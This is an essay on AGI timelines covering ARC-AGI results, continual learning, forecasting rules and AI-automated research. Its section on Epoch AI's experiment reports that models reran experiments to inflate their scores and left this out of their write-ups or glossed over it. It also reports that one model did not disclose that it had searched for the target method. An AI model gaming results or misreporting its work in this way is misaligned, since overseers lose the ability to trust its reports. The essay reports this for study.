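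The paper *ARC-AGI-3*, from Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation, reports that LLMs without reasoning at test time still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, so Chollet was right that scaling pretraining would not be enough. But developers soon solved most of the test by adding reinforcement learning and long chains of thought to the same kind of network.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, requires solvers to combine several rules. A typical puzzle takes a person about five minutes instead of 30 seconds, though every one was solved by at least two untrained people. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that o3 scored 3%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

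That rise is weaker evidence of efficient learning than it looks, because a company can generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers by program and train on the successful reasoning. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours. The model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, which matches ARC's colour code. Such practice belongs in the denominator of Chollet's definition, and nobody outside the companies knows how much the models had.

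### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has at most a few keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones. The designers tried to make the games different from one another. They treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions.

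The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people playing for the first time. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. Extra actions carry a quadratic penalty, as *Schema* (2026) explains. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets only a quarter of the credit for that level, so trying everything until something works scores badly.

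People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3. The best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its results at several settings. The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra again come from Mowshowitz's article.

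| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning switched off | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard harness discards the model's reasoning between requests, except for what the model writes in its notes. The adapted harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the history when it grows too long. Reports that compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% were therefore comparing scores from different tests, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

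The higher score is fair because the adapted harness contains no hints about the games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use. The adapted score matters more for forecasting the first AGI because it measures the whole system. The standard score still shows a weakness, since GPT-6 Astra could work out nearly every game but scored 37 points lower when it had to rely on notes to keep what it had learned. Patel described the same problem with his saxophone students, and it is a problem of retention rather than sample efficiency.

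The result on sample efficiency is about as clear as this kind of test can produce. With the adapted harness at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games, and says it was wrong.

These results are limited evidence about fast learning. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason at any length without lowering its score. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. The low scores may also have had causes other than slow learning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance on these games depends more on perception than on planning,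 and a shape that is obvious to the eye is hard to find in a grid of 4,096 numbers. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most new jobs. Aguilera Briones warns that tests of this kind may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. ARC Prize says it does not regard GPT-6 Astra as AGI, though the heads of some AI companies have spoken as if it were.

### How Chollet's forecast moved

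In 2024 Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, arguing that LLMs had drawn money and attention away from other approaches (requoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). After o3's result he accepted that something important had changed. By 2025 he described a shift to "test-time adaptation", in which systems adjust to a problem as they work on it, and he expected further progress to come from combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. At the end of that year ARC Prize (2025) still held that AGI needed new ideas.

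When ARC-AGI-3 came out, he said that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The scores then rose rapidly. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought his forecast for AGI forward. He is one of the few people in this dispute who said beforehand what would count as progress and changed their minds when it came.

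His tests are the field's closest equivalent to the measurements Fermi's group used to judge how far it was from a chain reaction. But Fermi's group knew from physics that k had to reach one, and there is no known equivalent for AGI. ARC Prize builds each new test from tasks that people find easy and current AI finds hard, so a low score at launch is little evidence of what AGI requires. How long each test lasted is more informative. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 well under two, and ARC-AGI-3 about six months, if the adapted harness counts.

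### Does AI still need thousands of times more experience?

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum post of November 2025, puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in 1,000. Its central example is AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II in 2019. AlphaStar first imitated recorded human games and then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. The post compares this with a deliberately exaggerated human case, a person who plays 16 hours a day from birth and turns professional at 35. That person would have played for about 23 years, and so would have learned at least 2,500 times faster than AlphaStar.

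Chollet's rules for a fair comparison require both learners to start with similar knowledge. A person learning StarCraft already knows what a soldier, a wall and a map are, while AlphaStar had only records of StarCraft. GPT-6 Astra began ARC-AGI-3 with broad knowledge, as people do, and needed fewer actions than they did. Its training took trillions of words, but a company pays for that training once and can then copy the result. If a million copies shared AlphaStar's 60,000 years of practice, each copy's share would be about 22 days.

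The post also asks why LLMs had not produced any correct new ideas in any field. That was a reasonable challenge in 2025, but AI systems have since met it by proving conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

Its argument about missing data has held up better. There are almost no public recordings of psychotherapy, and few of business negotiations or of workers using obscure machines. If AI needed thousands of times more examples than a trainee does, it could never learn these jobs. A pretrained model doesn't need that many for everything, but good results on games with quick, exact feedback are weak evidence about work where success takes months to show. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper similarly argues that reasoning models automate a field when the underlying model knows the field well and answers can be checked exactly. It is therefore unclear whether they can automate much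 ordinary work.

The post's case against simply adding more experience depends on an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord. According to the post, scaling up reinforcement learning for LLMs by as much again as companies already had would take a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year, for a modest gain in ability.

If that is right, nobody will reach AGI by repeating the same training on a larger scale. But the estimate assumes that training doesn't become more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve by about 200% a year, so the same result takes a third as much computation each year. At that rate, the electricity needed would fall from five times the world's annual supply to 1% of it in under six years, even without better chips. This is only a rough projection, because Epoch AI's figure comes mostly from pretraining and may not apply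 to reinforcement learning. Still, within a year of the post, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 62.7% on the standard harness, and no company used close to the world's annual electricity supply to achieve this.

A different objection also comes from AlphaStar, whose win rate levelled off. Some strong players suspected this was because the few hundred people at the top kept meeting it and learned how to beat it. AlphaStar could not learn from them because its weights were frozen. According to the post, a frozen program might win a five-game match but lose a hundred-game match played over a month.

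### Why a frozen network can't copy a learner

*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a March 2026 essay by Steven Byrnes, gives the most careful version of this objection. Byrnes thinks that the brain has a simple core of intelligence that LLMs lack. By continual learning he means developing new concepts as well as keeping track of facts. A 15-year-old who spends 20 years becoming a world expert acquires new concepts, builds others on them, and ends up seeing the field differently. Byrnes says that no system of notes could replace those 20 years, and that no context, however long, could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

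One might hope that an LLM could pick up this ability by imitating people who have it. Byrnes explains why he thinks it can't with an imaginary experiment:

1. A simple game-playing network learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, adjusting its weights over a million moves.
2. A transformer watches the whole process and learns to predict the network's next move at every stage.
3. Engineers freeze the transformer's weights and let it play on by itself.

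The original game-playing network would keep improving and might find strategies it had never tried, but Byrnes expects the transformer imitating it to stop near the level of play it has already been shown. To keep up, the transformer would have to reproduce millions of changes to the other network's weights using only its own activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it processes input. Solomonoff's ideal predictor could do this because its search covers every program, including the game-player's learning program. Training a transformer searches only among the things a transformer with fixed weights can do. Byrnes concludes that the practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will have learned after millions of steps is to run those steps, which means using the algorithm itself instead of imitating it.

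An LLM might imitate Joe as he is today, and also Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. But if category theory were missing from its training data, the LLM could not come to understand it by studying for a month, as Joe did.

Byrnes warns readers not to infer from his argument that LLMs are stupid or that they can't scale to superintelligence. The argument also leaves open whether a system built around an LLM could learn continually by changing its weights. He expects somebody to invent real continual learning eventually, and thinks it will look like ordinary training code. So his argument is against a frozen network with a long context, and the second premise of an architectural argument has to cover much more than that.

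### Can notes do the work of new weights?

Even the case against frozen networks is open to dispute. Merrill and Sabharwal's result implies that a transformer could train another network, given enough intermediate steps. Byrnes accepts this in principle but considers it irrelevant in practice.

As a test, he proposes training an LLM on data with all trace of linear algebra removed, then putting a linear algebra textbook in its context. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the book. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and the model has only a limited number of layers in which to work all this out. A person would study for weeks and reread the book with a changed brain, but the model's weights would stay the same.

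A commenter replied that the model doesn't have to understand everything in one pass. It could write a simple explanation of matrices, read it back, and use it to understand the next idea, and reinforcement learning could train it to write explanations that work well for it. Byrnes answered that these notes would just be more textbook material, which the model would again have to read without the concepts it needs.

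Nobody seems to have run this experiment, and the closest evidence is mixed. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra invented its own compact notation for objects, rules and plans, and still used such notes hundreds of moves into a game. So notes can carry some new concepts. But a game with a few rules is much shallower than linear algebra, and the model did far better when it could also keep its hidden reasoning.

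The answer matters more if work often requires new concepts. Another reader objected that models already complete eight-hour software tasks, which surely involve some learning. Byrnes replied that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do those tasks without learning anything new. He may be right, but his reply supports the other side, because if a day's skilled work requires no continual learning in his sense, a machine could do a great deal of valuable work without it.

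### Catastrophic forgetting

The obvious alternative is to keep training the model while people use it. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

A network with two weights, a and b, can show how learning a new task erases an old skill. Suppose the old task needs a + b to equal 2, and training has settled on a = 1 and b = 1. A new task needs a to equal 3. Gradient descent on the new task alone raises a to 3 and leaves b unchanged, since b has no effect on the new answers. The sum is now 4, so the network has lost the old skill, although a = 3 and b = −1 would have suited both tasks. Real networks store many skills in the same weights, so training on one new task can damage many of them.

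One remedy is replay, which mixes saved examples of old tasks into the new training, as *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (2025) describes. In the small network, this would lower b to −1. Replay needs access to the old data and adds computation to every update. A second obstacle is loss of plasticity, in which a network that has learned many tasks in a row can become worse at learning anything new. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas et al., 2023) found that fewer and fewer of a network's units stayed active as it moved between Atari games, which weakened the signals it learned from. A small change to how the units respond helped considerably.

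For years, researchers mostly studied these problems in networks that learn to recognize one new category of image after another. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) argues that the resulting methods often fail elsewhere, for example in robotics. Recent work on language models is closer to what an office worker's replacement would need:

- *Self-Adapting Language Models*, a 2025 paper from MIT, had a model rewrite a passage as study notes and train on them. It then answered 47.0% of questions about the passage from memory, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. As it studied more passages, it forgot the earlier ones.
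- *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, by researchers at Meta and Berkeley, also appeared in 2025. When they taught new facts to a small model in the ordinary way, its score on an older set of questions fell by 89%. Changing only the few memory slots most relevant to the new facts cut the loss to 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well.
- In February 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of extra weights for the main model. The model could then find a planted fact almost perfectly in texts more than four times as long as its context.

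These advances reduce forgetting and make it hard to argue that LLMs cannot learn after training, but they mostly concern facts in documents. To become a better editor over six months, a system must also decide which experiences hold a lesson and turn them into training examples, without degrading its other abilities. No published method does all of this well.

### What companies do instead

Developers of the leading systems still keep the weights fixed during use, and rely on software around the model to save notes, search old sessions and condense long histories. Context windows have also grown, and one of a million tokens holds about 750,000 English words, roughly what a person says aloud in seven weeks.

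The companies also retrain their models. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about two months after GPT-6 Astra, so a product can improve from month to month even though each version is frozen. Customers benefit from what the company has learned from everyone, but the model won't have learned how a particular customer's firm works unless the firm shares its data or trains its own version. Otherwise, the system depends on its notes for that knowledge.

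Hardly anyone measures how well this arrangement works, so it is hard to judge. Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley who designs tests of continual learning, complains that the field discusses how smart agents are but not how much they learn. An ARC-AGI-3 game ends within hundreds of moves, but a test of retention would have to give a system the same job for weeks and compare its improvement with a new employee's.

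In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and for the rest of his life Molaison could hardly form a lasting memory of a new fact or event. Two years after the operation, he still scored above average on an intelligence test. He could hold a conversation and enjoyed crosswords, but he could not live on his own. So an adult who has already learned a great deal can lose the ability to store new facts, and with it the ability to do most jobs unaided, and still be intelligent in the ordinary sense.

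An LLM has the same deficit as Molaison, but unlike him it can use software to search everything it has ever read or written in under a second. If an AGI only has to do most paid work, these notes and a new version every few months would be enough, provided they could carry the system through a long job. Byrnes's argument suggests that they would not be enough for an AGI that has to found a new science by itself, and that some part of such a system would have to keep changing its weights.

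## If an idea is still missing, how long might it take to find?

Even if AGI needs something that no system built around an LLM can have, anyone who concludes that AGI is not near still has to show that finding the missing idea will take a long time. Byrnes, for example, thinks LLMs are the wrong design but expects the right one within about 5 to 25 years.

### Alexander's rule of thumb

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should still give AGI a fair chance of arriving soon. He expects the first AGI to be a neural network, because the brain is one, and probably to use deep learning, which trains networks with many layers. The missing idea might then be about as big as the transformer, which is nine years old, or at most as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

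To turn these ages into forecasts he uses Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted for a while will probably last about as long again. His figures follow from one assumption, that today is a random moment in the gap between the last big advance and the next. Let T be the number of years since the last advance and R the unknown number of years until the next. The fraction of the gap that has already passed, T / (T + R), is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The next advance comes within t years only if that fraction is at least T / (T + t), and the chance of this is

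1 − T / (T + t) = t / (t + T).

The chance reaches 25% when t is T / 3, 50% when t is T, and 75% when t is 3T. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reasoned this way in 1969 when he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He gave the wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years after his visit.

| Last comparable advance | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of another by | 50% by | 75% by |
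|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 |

Alexander emphasizes the 25% column. Its estimate of three to five years is about how long many people expect AGI to take if LLMs are enough, so he argues that needing a new paradigm doesn't justify ignoring the risk. This is a good answer to someone who treats AGI as a distant problem. It is a weaker objection to the third premise, because by the same rule even an advance the size of the transformer is more likely than not to take more than eight years, and has a 10% chance of taking more than 81.

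### Where the rule could mislead

The result depends heavily on which past advance is the right comparison. Alexander's list also includes chain of thought, which he dates to 2024, and the first neural networks of the 1950s. The 25% point is eight months away if the missing idea is only as big as chain of thought, and about 23 years away if it is as big as the neural network itself. Choosing between these requires knowing roughly what is missing, and the sceptics disagree about that.

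Today may not be a random moment either, because people argue most about AGI just after a big advance, early in the gap before the next one. Someone who applied the rule in 2018, a year after the transformer, would have estimated a 25% chance of an equally big advance within four months.

The rule also leaves out earlier gaps, but including them changes the estimates little. Alexander lists three advances at least as deep as modern deep learning in about 75 years: neural networks, the multilayer perceptron of 1967 and deep learning. If such advances come at random, at a constant average rate of one every 25 years, there is a 25% chance of another within about seven years instead of five, and a 50% chance within 17 years instead of 16. But this rate is based on only three advances, and one of the gaps lasted 43 years.

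A bigger difficulty is that the next advance may not be the one AGI needs. Diffusion models transformed image generation in the early 2020s but didn't give LLMs a way to retain what they learn. If advances as important as the transformer come every nine years on average, and each has a one in three chance of supplying the missing idea, it would take nearly eight years to reach a 25% chance of finding it. It would take under three years if every such advance supplied it.

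Turning an idea into a working system also takes time. Alexander points out that the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent mostly on scaling up, and that companies now have the chips to train a new design at full size immediately. But data may be a bottleneck. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model start-up Odyssey, told the publication Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". They need far more data, ideally first-person video of ordinary tasks, and start-ups are paying people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took four years even though the training text was already online.

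Alexander expects the search to go faster than Lindy's Law implies, because AI has added researchers unusually fast. New ideas may get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones, but fields usually add researchers as they age, and he thinks the two effects roughly cancel. For example, Nicholas Bloom and other economists estimated in 2020 that keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, yet the doubling had continued.

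He also argues that a missing idea may cause little delay, because companies won't risk new paradigms while LLMs keep improving with scale. If LLMs stall, he expects companies to spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already have before progress resumes at its old rate. This assumes that one of those proposals works. The market for expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, collapsed in the late 1980s. Their eventual replacement, multilayer neural networks, was already available, and researchers had popularized the standard way of training them in 1986. These networks still took more than twenty years to produce major results, partly because computers were too slow and data too scarce. Companies now have far more computing power and data, but a method that needs something else they lack could take just as long.

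### An unknown number of insights

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on AI alignment, proposes in his 2023 essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that people will first make AGI by combining a set of significant ideas about intelligence, such as gradient descent, search and probability distributions. He thinks we probably lack more than one of the necessary ideas, but he has almost no sense of how many. Each idea may also depend on the one before, in which case adding people would do little to speed up their discovery.

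He suggests modelling the wait with a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes how long it takes for a given number of events to happen if they come at random at a steady rate. With insights arriving every five years on average, an invented rate, the chance of having them all within ten years would be:

| Missing insights | Chance of finding all of them within ten years |
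|---|---|
| 1 | 86% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 5 | 5% |

Someone who considers the five rows equally likely should say about 40%. Benson-Tilsen's estimate was much lower, with a 3 to 10% chance that AGI would arrive in the next 10 to 15 years and a further 40 to 45% chance over the following 45, for a median of about 2075. That is 0.2 to 1% a year at first and about 1% a year afterwards, so no decade stands out. He does not put much weight on the numbers, and says the remaining insights could be only a couple of decades away. But if he has almost no idea how many insights are missing, he should take the first row of the table seriously, and it's hard to see how he gets as low as 3%.

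Benson-Tilsen's replies to arguments for AGI soon are more persuasive than his numbers. The researcher Carl Shulman, for example, argues that AGI is unusually likely in any given year now because AI companies are moving much faster than before through the amounts of computation that might be enough for it. Benson-Tilsen answers that this argument works only if every necessary input is growing, and that original thinking about intelligence is growing much more slowly than computation. Many new researchers apply and vary the same few ideas.

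He also rejects the idea that AGI must be close because nobody can see an obstacle. A bridge doesn't hold weight just because nothing is stopping it. Building a version of the missing X wouldn't necessarily mean AGI is close either. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess through self-play, by playing against copies of itself, but children's play and the competition between evolving animals are much richer forms of self-play. Patel likewise expects the first version of continual learning to fall well short of the human one.

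### Demski's replies

In 2025 Benson-Tilsen debated the question with Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. He understood Demski to give about even odds to a rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029. Demski admits in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* that his forecast depends on whom he has been talking to. His median is decades away after he talks with Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after he talks with Daniel Kokotajlo. This is a good reason not to count forecasts by people who all know one another as fully independent.

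Benson-Tilsen's main evidence is that LLMs show little sign of forming concepts for themselves. Children mostly work out what a chair is on their own and then attach the word to it. He thinks LLMs take their concepts from human data, and that those concepts do not grow or change to fit new situations as people's do. A person who talks fluently about category theory can usually recognize its structures in an unfamiliar problem, but an LLM may produce the same sentences without that ability, so its fluency is weaker evidence of understanding.

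Demski began with a simple trend. GPT-1 wrote roughly like a child at elementary school in 2018, GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023 and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student in 2024, so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped near the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence at all, because the training data came from people. Demski accepted this objection and gave a better argument, based on how companies had already raised that ceiling:

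- A model that only imitates text can at best match what people write in quantity.
- Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognize as good, which may be better than what they can produce.
- Training on problems with checkable answers removes the human judge, so a model can learn from reasoning that no person wrote.

These changes reached users in 2022 and 2024, and Demski expected more in the next four years. He also suggested that models might infer things that aren't in their data. In one experiment, researchers trained an LLM only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and it could sometimes write the function's code.

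Demski agreed that the LLMs of the time did badly at novel work. When he asked for proofs of new theorems, the model's proofs often assumed the conclusion. He suspected this was mostly because training had taught models to please the user instead of admitting they were stuck. AI systems have since proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which supports his view that the weakness was not fundamental. Benson-Tilsen can reply that a proof may be new without containing a concept the system formed for itself. He would then need to say what would count as evidence of such a concept, because otherwise no AI achievement could change his mind.

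At an earlier debate, an audience member named Mateusz objected that Demski could suggest a fix for each shortcoming Benson-Tilsen named, but there would presumably be more that nobody had named yet. Mateusz compared this to whack-a-mole. Demski replied that missing one problem could be fatal in AI safety, but researchers trying to make AI more capable can try again when they fail.

That is right, but unlimited attempts only mean that researchers don't have to solve everything at once. They could still need forty years. To predict a date, Demski has to say how many problems remain and how quickly people can solve them, and Benson-Tilsen started with that same uncertainty.

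Demski addressed the possibility that LLMs have one deep flaw by pointing to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as many words as a child hears. With small design changes and repeated passes over the data, transformers reached roughly GPT-2's level. He also noted that larger models learn more from the same data, so size might explain part of the gap between LLMs and people. Both points are good reasons to doubt that LLMs must always need vastly more text than people, although a child who has heard that many words understands much more than GPT-2 did.

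His other reply is that LLMs could shorten the wait by finding the remaining ideas themselves. They would need to become good enough at AI research to do this, but they wouldn't have to match people at everything.

### Can AI do the searching?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers. In the human method, SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours on AI chips, without internet access. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

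Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and some of the gain came from something the task's rules didn't allow. After correcting for both, Epoch AI credited it with 15%, and even that seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to get a better score by chance, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

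Newer models did better, though they had probably seen the answer. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO. Its account of the work never mentioned SDPO, but it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and abandoned the attempt after several bad results. Fable 5 didn't match the original score even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Both Fable models failed to carry out a known idea, which is informative because having the idea is supposed to be the hard part.

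The comparison still holds the models to a harsh standard. SDPO is one success that Epoch AI chose from the published literature, and nobody knows how many human teams would find something equally good with the same chips and starting point, though most would probably fail. The test shows that these models couldn't produce such a method on demand, which is harder than helping to search for one.

Agents showed similar weaknesses in other tests. Researchers working with the newsletter AI as Normal Technology gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars and six days. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the people who wrote the unpublished papers reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them within a day based on poor data, and spent less than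 half of their budget for model use. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers they were judging, which may have made them stricter. Prime Intellect found that no agent produced a fundamentally new method in a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, although Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the others.

AI companies nevertheless report that AI does much of their research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "led" means Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Business Today notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate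 AI's work.

The 26% and Epoch AI's 15% are compatible because they measure different things. A company's research consists mostly of writing code, starting experiments and watching them run, and a model can lead much of this without having an important idea. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's staff said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, though one researcher said that an agent had suggested important ideas in pretraining. Another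 thought he was still better than the models at judging which ideas were worth pursuing, but wasn't at all sure that this would stay true for long.

AI can shorten the search even if it supplies no ideas, because it can make ideas easier to test. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

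If AI doubled the speed of the whole search, Alexander's median for an advance as big as deep learning would fall from 16 years to eight. But AI may speed up only part of the work. If half the time goes on engineering and experiments and half on thinking of what to try, making the first half ten times faster would cut a 16-year search to just under nine years, and making it infinitely fast would still leave eight years of thinking. That thinking may still depend on people. METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to an Anthropic co-founder's summary in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat. In June, Anthropic had described Claude as able to handle the incremental work *between* major paradigm shifts, according to The Decoder. Someone who thinks AGI needs such a shift can therefore accept all these figures and still expect to wait for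 a person to think of it.

### Who is paying for alternatives

Investors are also paying more people to look. The sums below come from Transformer's survey of start-ups in mid-2026.

| Company | Main bet | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | World models that predict the effects of actions | Over $1 billion |
| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | Models that generate interactive worlds | $1 billion |
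| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | Reinforcement learning without human data | Over $1 billion |
| Odyssey (Oliver Cameron) | General-purpose world models | $310 million |
| Unreasonable Labs (Yuan Cao) | LLMs combined with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million |

Together that is at least $3.3 billion, very unevenly divided. Unreasonable Labs' $13.5 million would pay for about 22 typical OpenAI researchers' use of AI agents for a working year, based on the $2,400 a day per researcher, at list prices, that OpenAI reported for October. Silver's approach is the furthest from LLMs. He led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research, including the work on AlphaZero, and wants a system to learn from its own experience without imitating people. Ineffable has no product, and most real-world tasks don't provide the clear result that AlphaZero got at the end of every chess game.

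The funding is weak evidence about what AGI requires, since a world model could make money in video games or robotics even if AGI never needed one. It does matter for how long the search will take. If each of five projects had an independent 5% chance of finding the missing idea within five years, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 23%. Benson-Tilsen would object that the projects are not independent. Three of the five are building world models, and if that is the wrong idea, all three will probably fail.

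The large companies are also looking for new ideas, although Alexander expected them to avoid new paradigms while scaling still worked. Google DeepMind and Meta have hired people to build world models, and OpenAI recruited Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. If a start-up finds one, companies like his already have the chips to try it at full scale.

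## How have past claims about what AI needs turned out?

Since the 1950s, people have made claims about what machines still need to be intelligent, and many of those claims have now been tested in some way. The results help show how far to trust similar claims today, but only once it is clear what each claim predicted.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) recommends extracting a testable prediction from each claim, without exaggerating or understating the claim to suit one side. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, for example, argued in 1961 that no machine can match a human mind. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has a true sentence it cannot prove, and Lucas thought that a person can see that the sentence is true. His argument puts no limit on what a machine can do, so nobody can test it directly. Armstrong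 and colleagues extract a weaker prediction from it, that advanced AI will have trouble with self-reference. They also look for hidden assumptions, and find that Lucas assumed a real program behaves like a perfect logician rather than a fallible person.

### Symbols, bodies and chess

In their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon hypothesized that being a physical symbol system is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. They defined such a system as a machine that stores symbols as physical patterns, combines them into expressions, and can copy, change and delete those expressions. By "necessary" they meant that any generally intelligent system "will prove upon analysis to be a physical symbol system" (quoted in Serendip Studio's *Physical Symbol System Hypothesis*). By "sufficient" they meant that people could organize any large enough symbol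 system to be generally intelligent.

To argue that symbol systems were sufficient for general intelligence, Newell and Simon could point to programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles. The award citation that opens *1975 ACM Turing* credits them with showing that their methods were enough "to solve interesting problems", which is much less than general intelligence. *Computer Science as Empirical Enquiry*, a set of notes on their Turing Award lecture, explains that their argument for necessity relied partly on models of human thought that worked like symbol systems. They also pointed out that nobody had a specific rival account of how intelligence might work. That was a weak reason, because a rival could still appear, as multilayer neural networks did in the 1980s.

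The sufficiency half of the physical symbol system hypothesis has survived, but it is a weak claim. Any general-purpose computer is a physical symbol system, so this half is true if any program could be generally intelligent. Whether the necessity half holds depends on where one looks for the symbols. An LLM runs on a digital computer, so its hardware meets the requirement however its weights work. If the claim is that a system must represent its *thoughts* as explicit symbols, LLMs are evidence against it to the extent that they are intelligent, since nobody built such symbols into them. The research programme that went with the hypothesis, in which people tried to reach general intelligence by writing rules by hand, clearly failed.

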